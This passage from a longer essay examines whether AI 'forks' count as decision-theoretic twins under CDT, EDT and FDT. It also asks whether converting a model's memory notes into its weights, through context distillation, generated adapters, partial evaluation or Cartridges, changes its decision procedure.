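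Another commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that CDT also has to imagine the impossible, because in a deterministic world a CDT agent still compares acts that she was never going to choose. Schwarz denies that this puts CDT in the same position as FDT. A causal theorist who imagines an agent taking one box can imagine a possible world in which the agent's decision function outputs "one box".

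CDT does worse by ignoring the link between an agent and her copies. The appendix to *Pragmatic FDT* describes a predictor that runs the same prediction before and after a CDT agent chooses, and then looks at her choice. She expects the two predictions to agree. But when she compares her options, she can't treat either prediction as tied to her choice, however often she has seen them match. The appendix cites Oesterheld and Conitzer, who in 2021 described a CDT agent who faces a reliable predictor and voluntarily takes a bet that loses money on average.

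An evidential theorist needs the probability that the other fork will cooperate given each of her choices, which she could estimate from records of past games. Suppose the second fork cooperated in 70 per cent of the games in which the first cooperated, and in 40 per cent of those in which the first defected. Cooperating is then worth $700,000 on average and defecting $401,000, so she cooperates.

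The evidential theorist has to choose which games to count. The correlation might exist only because some operators gave both forks a note in favour of cooperation. A fork that has read its own notes should then count only games in which the first fork had similar notes. If the second fork cooperated in 70 per cent of those games whatever the first did, defecting is worth $701,000 and the fork should defect. The evidential theorist therefore also has to work out which notes matter, although she can treat this as a statistical question.

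A fork might also have so many records of its own choices that it is certain what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT then recommends the act the agent is certain it will take, because the agent can't calculate probabilities given an act it considers impossible. Schwarz replies that many theorists think such probabilities can still be defined.

Some functional theorists hope to replace the graph G with conditional probabilities too. A fork would ask how likely W(m₂, d) is to be "cooperate" given that W(m₁, d) is, without needing an arrow between them. No one has yet formally defined probabilities conditional on false mathematical claims. Critics in the 2026 dispute add that this version would give the wrong advice about the smoking lesion. If an agent learned that her decision function outputs "smoke", that would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she would refuse to smoke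 even though smoking does her no harm.

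## Whether moving memory into the weights changes the procedure

An operator can train a fork until it answers without its notes as it used to answer with them. The content of the notes is then in the weights, and the memory file is empty. If the decision procedure is the weights alone, the fork now has a new one, even if all its answers have stayed the same. If the procedure is the weights together with the memory, both parts have changed. Both results are hard to accept, so this training is a good test of the two views.

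### Fixing an input in advance

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that we can always turn part of a program's input into part of the program. Let run(p, x, y) be the output of program p on the inputs x and y. By Kleene's s-m-n theorem, there is a computable function s such that, for all p, x and y:

run(s(p, x), y) = run(p, x, y)

Given p and x, the function s returns the text of a new program that needs only y. If p never finishes on x and y, the new program never finishes on y either. The theorem's name comes from its general version, which fixes m inputs and leaves n free. (That m is a number, not a fork's memory.)

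The simplest s writes a program that puts x in front of y and then does whatever p does. An agent's software does much the same when it copies notes into the context ahead of a question. Partial evaluation goes further and carries out in advance the steps that depend only on the fixed input. Here is a program that raises x to the power n:

```
power(n, x):
    r = 1
    while n > 0:
        r = r × x
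        n = n − 1
    return r
```

Suppose n is always 3. Without knowing x, a partial evaluator can work out that the test "n > 0" will succeed three times and then fail. It can therefore drop the tests and the subtractions, which leaves only the multiplications:

```
cube(x):
    return x × x × x
```

power(3, x) and cube(x) give the same result for every x. For example, both give 125 when x is 5. But cube has no loop, and its text doesn't contain the number 3, which was data for power.

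In the 1970s Yoshihiko Futamura applied this idea to interpreters. Much of an interpreter's work is finding and decoding the instructions of a program p. This work depends mostly on p, so once we fix p, a partial evaluator can do most of it in advance. Only the actions that p calls for remain, written in the interpreter's own language. A compiler translates a program into another language, so an interpreter specialised to p is in effect a compiled version of p. If we specialised Turing's universal machine to Davis's test for oddness, the result would no longer have to search for a matching rule after every digit.

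Applied to a frozen model, the same idea would give a new network W′ such that, for every dilemma d,

W′(d) = W(m, d)

The s-m-n theorem guarantees a program that responds to every input as W does when given the notes, but that program could be W with the notes attached. The theorem doesn't guarantee that changing W's weights can have the same effect.

### Notes as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive a change of weights that has the same effect as a piece of context. A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, attention produces a list of numbers for the current token, and a feedforward network then multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, L, and processes the result. Let a be the list that attention produces without the notes, and a* the list it produces with them. To replace the notes, we need a change ΔL for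 which (L + ΔL)a = La*. The smallest such change is

ΔL = L(a* − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is the list a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. The formula requires that a isn't zero. It also assumes a single block in which attention affects the output only through L. Most transformers have skip connections, which also carry attention's output around the feedforward network. For a stack of blocks with such connections, Dherin and colleagues therefore add a* − a to a second set of weights in each block.

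We can check the formula by hand if the lists and the matrix are single numbers. Let L = 2, a = 3 and a* = 5. Then ΔL = 2 × 2 × 3/9 = 4/3, and the changed weight gives 10/3 × 3 = 10, the same as 2 × 5. Now suppose another token has a = 4 and the notes again raise it to 5. The output should still be 10, but the changed weight gives about 13.3, because this token needs a change of 1/2 instead of 4/3.

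The formula therefore gives a different set of weights for each token, not one network W′ that works for every dilemma. Dherin and colleagues tested it in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression (fitting straight-line relationships to numbers), and the outputs with the changed weights matched those with the context to about one part in a million. They also averaged the changes for up to 100 sample queries into one fixed "thought patch" for a single-layer transformer. With more samples, the patched model's answers to new queries came closer to those of the model with the context, but still matched them only approximately. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the formula to more token positions and more realistic blocks, and also test it on linear regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates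 in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version for blocks like those in the Gemma models, provided certain intermediate values are not zero.

In a simpler kind of transformer, notes can be converted into weights exactly and permanently. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, study networks in which each token in the context adds its own contribution to a running total. They show that changing the existing weights isn't enough in general, because if the rest of the input is all zeros, those weights produce zero whatever their values, while the notes would still have contributed something. They therefore add a new term to the network and set it equal to the notes' total contribution. The network then behaves exactly as if it had read the notes. In GPT-2, which has ordinary attention, the method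 is only approximate.

This new term is hard to classify as either weights or memory. It is a stored parameter of the network, but it is also a sum over the tokens of the notes, and an operator can delete it to recover the original model.

### Training notes into a network

Most practical methods rely on training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes context distillation, in which a model without a context C learns to imitate the original model with C. Training minimises

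D( p₀(X | C), p(X) )

where p₀ gives the original model's probabilities for a text X, p gives the trained model's, and D measures how far apart they are. The paper compares repeated distillation to giving the model "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity". *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes systems that first collect experience as text and later train it into their weights.

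Newer methods generate the weight change directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to read a document and produce an adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies the main model's weights. Producing the adapter takes less than a second. *SHINE* (2026) and *Internalizer* (2026) describe similar generators. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), the generator learns from the same frozen model reading the context and question together, so its target corresponds exactly to W(m, d).

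Charakorn and colleagues compared their adapters with ordinary distillation on three sets of questions about long documents, using a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the model's score with the document (truncated where necessary) in its context.

| Question set | Generated adapter | Distillation on 25 generated questions | Distillation on the test question itself |
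|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7% | 74.5% | 90.1% |
| QASPER | 53.4% | 48.0% | 94.5% |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.1% | 52.8% | 104.1% |

Training a model on the exact question it will face works well, but preparing it for unknown questions is much harder. The same problem arises in the theory, where each token needs its own change of weights.

These percentages give the model credit for questions it could have answered without the document. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, use a stricter measure, which is the share of the improvement due to the context that remains after the context is removed. After 50 successive factual edits to a model with 14 billion parameters, their method kept 88.9 per cent of that improvement and 99.8 per cent of the model's original performance on questions the edits were not supposed to affect. The new parameters can become part of the model's ordinary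 weights, so no separate adapter remains.

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compress the memory without changing the model's weights. As a transformer reads a text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token, which attention uses later. A Cartridge is a much smaller set of keys and values, trained to have the same effect as the full set, and is no longer readable text. On average, it matched the quality of answers with the text in context and took up 38.6 times less memory.

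### Converting two forks overnight

Suppose the forks in pair 1, whose notes differ only about the weather, would both cooperate in the twin dilemma. Their operator then replaces them with two networks without notes, W₁′ and W₂′. Each gives the same answer as its original to every dilemma, whatever the payoffs and whoever the other player is. The new networks have different weights and the same empty memory, like a pair of type 4, whereas the forks had the same weights and different memories.

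If the weights are the procedure, the forks ran the same procedure in the evening but different ones by morning. A theorist who advised them on that basis would tell them to cooperate before the conversion and defect after it. Following the new advice would cost each fork $999,000, although the operator had changed only how it stores a note about rain.

Under the strict version of the second view, the conversion doesn't change the result for these forks, since they were never twins. But the view fails for exact copies. Two copies of W with the same memory m are twins under this view. If the operator converts one copy to (W′, no memory) and leaves the other as (W, m), they are no longer twins under it.

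The general argument's first premise is that the conversion preserves what the fork would choose in every relevant dilemma. Its second is that twinship depends only on how two agents' choices are connected across those dilemmas. If both are true, moving a note into the weights can't make two agents twins or stop them from being twins, so the difference between weights and memory can't be what separates twins from other agents.

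A functional theorist might reject the second premise, since FDT requires more than matching choices. But W′ matches the original fork because it was trained to copy the original's answers. If W(m, d) had been "defect", the training would have taught W′ to defect. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept this kind of link between a calculator and the scribe who writes down what it displays. So if the two original forks' choices were linked, their replacements' choices are too.

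### When the copy is imperfect

No one has shown an exact conversion for a large language model with ordinary attention. The losses in the table are substantial, and they may build up. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that performance falls when researchers repeat a common form of distillation over several rounds. An agent that moved its notes into its weights every night might drift far from one that kept them as text.

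A model may also use the same information differently depending on whether it is in the context or the weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models often generalise more flexibly from context than from training. For example, they can fail to reverse a relation they learned in training. A fork with the note "the vendor at stall two is a copy of me" in its context may easily conclude that it is a copy of that vendor. A fork trained on the sentence might not, and might then defect. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that small transformers tended to compare new cases with individual examples in their context, but to apply rules they had learned in their weights. The difference was smaller in large pretrained language models. If a fork behaved like the small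 transformers, moving a log of ten games from its context into its weights might change the log's effect.

These results show that a particular conversion may produce an agent that isn't a twin of the original. In that case, the agents aren't twins because their choices differ, not because their notes are stored in different places. An edited note that changed one answer in ten across the relevant dilemmas would make two agents differ just as much as training that changed the same answers. The exact conversion for simpler transformers also shows that at least some networks can store the effect of notes as parameters without loss.

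A fork also doesn't need a perfect copy to have a reason to cooperate. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, a functional theorist cooperates if the probability that the other player shares her function is above one in a thousand. The scores above measure the quality of answers about documents, not this probability. But because the threshold is so low, an imperfect conversion could leave the advice unchanged.

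### Effects on unrelated questions

A conversion can also change answers unrelated to the notes. Charakorn and colleagues gave their model questions without the passages that contained the answers, and put the sentence "You are a useful assistant" in its context instead. The model scored 0.201, but only 0.096 when they turned that sentence into an adapter. They suspect that the generator had learned to treat every question as being about the text it had just converted. Converting the same sentence by ordinary distillation did not lower the score, which was 0.211.

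Eyuboglu and colleagues found a similar difference between adapters and compact stores. As they enlarged the adapter, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent. With a trained store of keys and values, it fell only to 54.3 per cent. The adapter's changes to the network applied to every question, and larger adapters interfered more with what the model already knew.

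Such damage affects whether a fork is still a twin only if it extends to the dilemmas we used to define twins. A fork that has forgotten some chemistry remains a twin if W′ still matches the original across those dilemmas, though the loss may matter a great deal to the operator.

### Notes that someone can delete

The hardest objection to answer is that text is easy to inspect and change. Suppose a fork in pair 3 obeys the note "always defect", and the operator trains the note's effect into a second copy. Both copies defect in every dilemma. If the operator then deletes the note from the first copy's file, that copy may start to cooperate, while the second keeps defecting. The copies made the same choices but would have behaved differently in other circumstances, and decision theory is largely about such counterfactuals.

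*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) uses this difference to decide where an agent should keep information. It recommends the context for information that has a limited purpose and that someone may want to remove later, and a lasting form of learning for changes in behaviour that should persist without help from the context. This is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't imply that the two copies choose differently today.

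Whether the copies are twins depends on which changes in circumstances count. If the payoffs or the other player changed, both copies would keep their current procedures, so their responses to such changes help show whether those procedures match. Deleting "always defect", however, changes one of the agents. Retraining W would also change that agent, yet nobody would deny that two exact copies are twins just because someone could retrain one of them.

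The objection succeeds when editing is part of the game. If the operator reviews all text files before each round but never retrains the networks, a fork with written notes and its converted copy may be twins in the first round but not in the second. If we count the operator's edits as inputs, along with the payoffs, the two agents compute different functions because they respond differently to the same edit.

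Being able to read the notes can matter even if nobody edits them. In the experiment with altered memories, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a fork thinks the other player shares its function with probability q, and otherwise expects it to defect. Cooperating gains 2 points if the functions are the same and loses 1 if they aren't, so the fork should cooperate if q is above one-third. After reading "cooperate with my copies" in the other player's file, it might put q at 0.9. If it had only the other player's weights, it might put q at 0.2 and defect. The conversion would then have ended cooperation without changing either agent's function, because it removed the evidence that their functions were the same.

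How easily information can be edited also doesn't depend on whether it is stored in weights or in memory. An operator can delete an adapter as easily as a file, whereas a Cartridge has no sentences to edit. *vSFT* (2026) notes that generated adapters let people store and edit information in ordinary language and turn it into weights only when they need it. An operator could then change the fork's weights within moments by deleting "always defect" from the stored text and generating a new adapter.

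### What each view has to give up

The view that the weights are the procedure fails the test as it stands, because it implies that two agents can stop running the same procedure when their memories are moved into the weights overnight. Its defenders could say that the shared base model is the procedure and that any adapter counts as memory. But once the adapter has been merged into the ordinary weights, we can identify the base only from the network's history. They could instead require that the agents share the process of choosing a policy. The two forks may well meet that requirement after the conversion, but the weights would no longer define the procedure.

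The strict version of the second view fails too. In a looser version, the procedure is whatever W and m do together. This fits Futamura's result well, since compiling a program doesn't change what it does. But defenders of this version still have to say when two combinations do the same thing. If they compare only the answers, they have adopted the third view. If they also compare the steps, the conversion may again change the procedure, as it does for power and cube, which reach the same result by different steps.

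The view that only the function matters passes the test, because a successful conversion preserves the function by definition. Its supporters have to choose the range of dilemmas before the test has a definite result, and they have to count edits to the notes as inputs if someone may change the notes during the game. They must also decide what to say about agents that reach the same answers without the same reasoning. In one experiment in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a model works through problems step by step and is then trained to give the final answer immediately. If a fork originally compared the payoffs of several policies, a similar conversion might leave it with only a habit of giving the answers that the comparison produced.

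The original and the converted fork are still twins on the plain version of the third view, but they may not be on the stricter version, which also requires them to compare the options in the same way. Unfamiliar payoffs would probably expose a fork that had learned only a list of answers. If the fork never failed on any relevant dilemma, it would differ from the original only in how it reasoned, and another player would probably have no reason to treat it differently.

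The fourth view also passes, but it gives no advice. Before the conversion, the forks in pair 1 can be accurately described as one network with two sets of notes. Afterwards that description is false, though they may still share lower-level ones, such as one chip running two sets of weights. The operator has changed which descriptions the forks share without changing any choice. A player deciding whether to cooperate therefore learns little from the shared descriptions and still has to find out how the other fork would respond to the dilemmas they might face.
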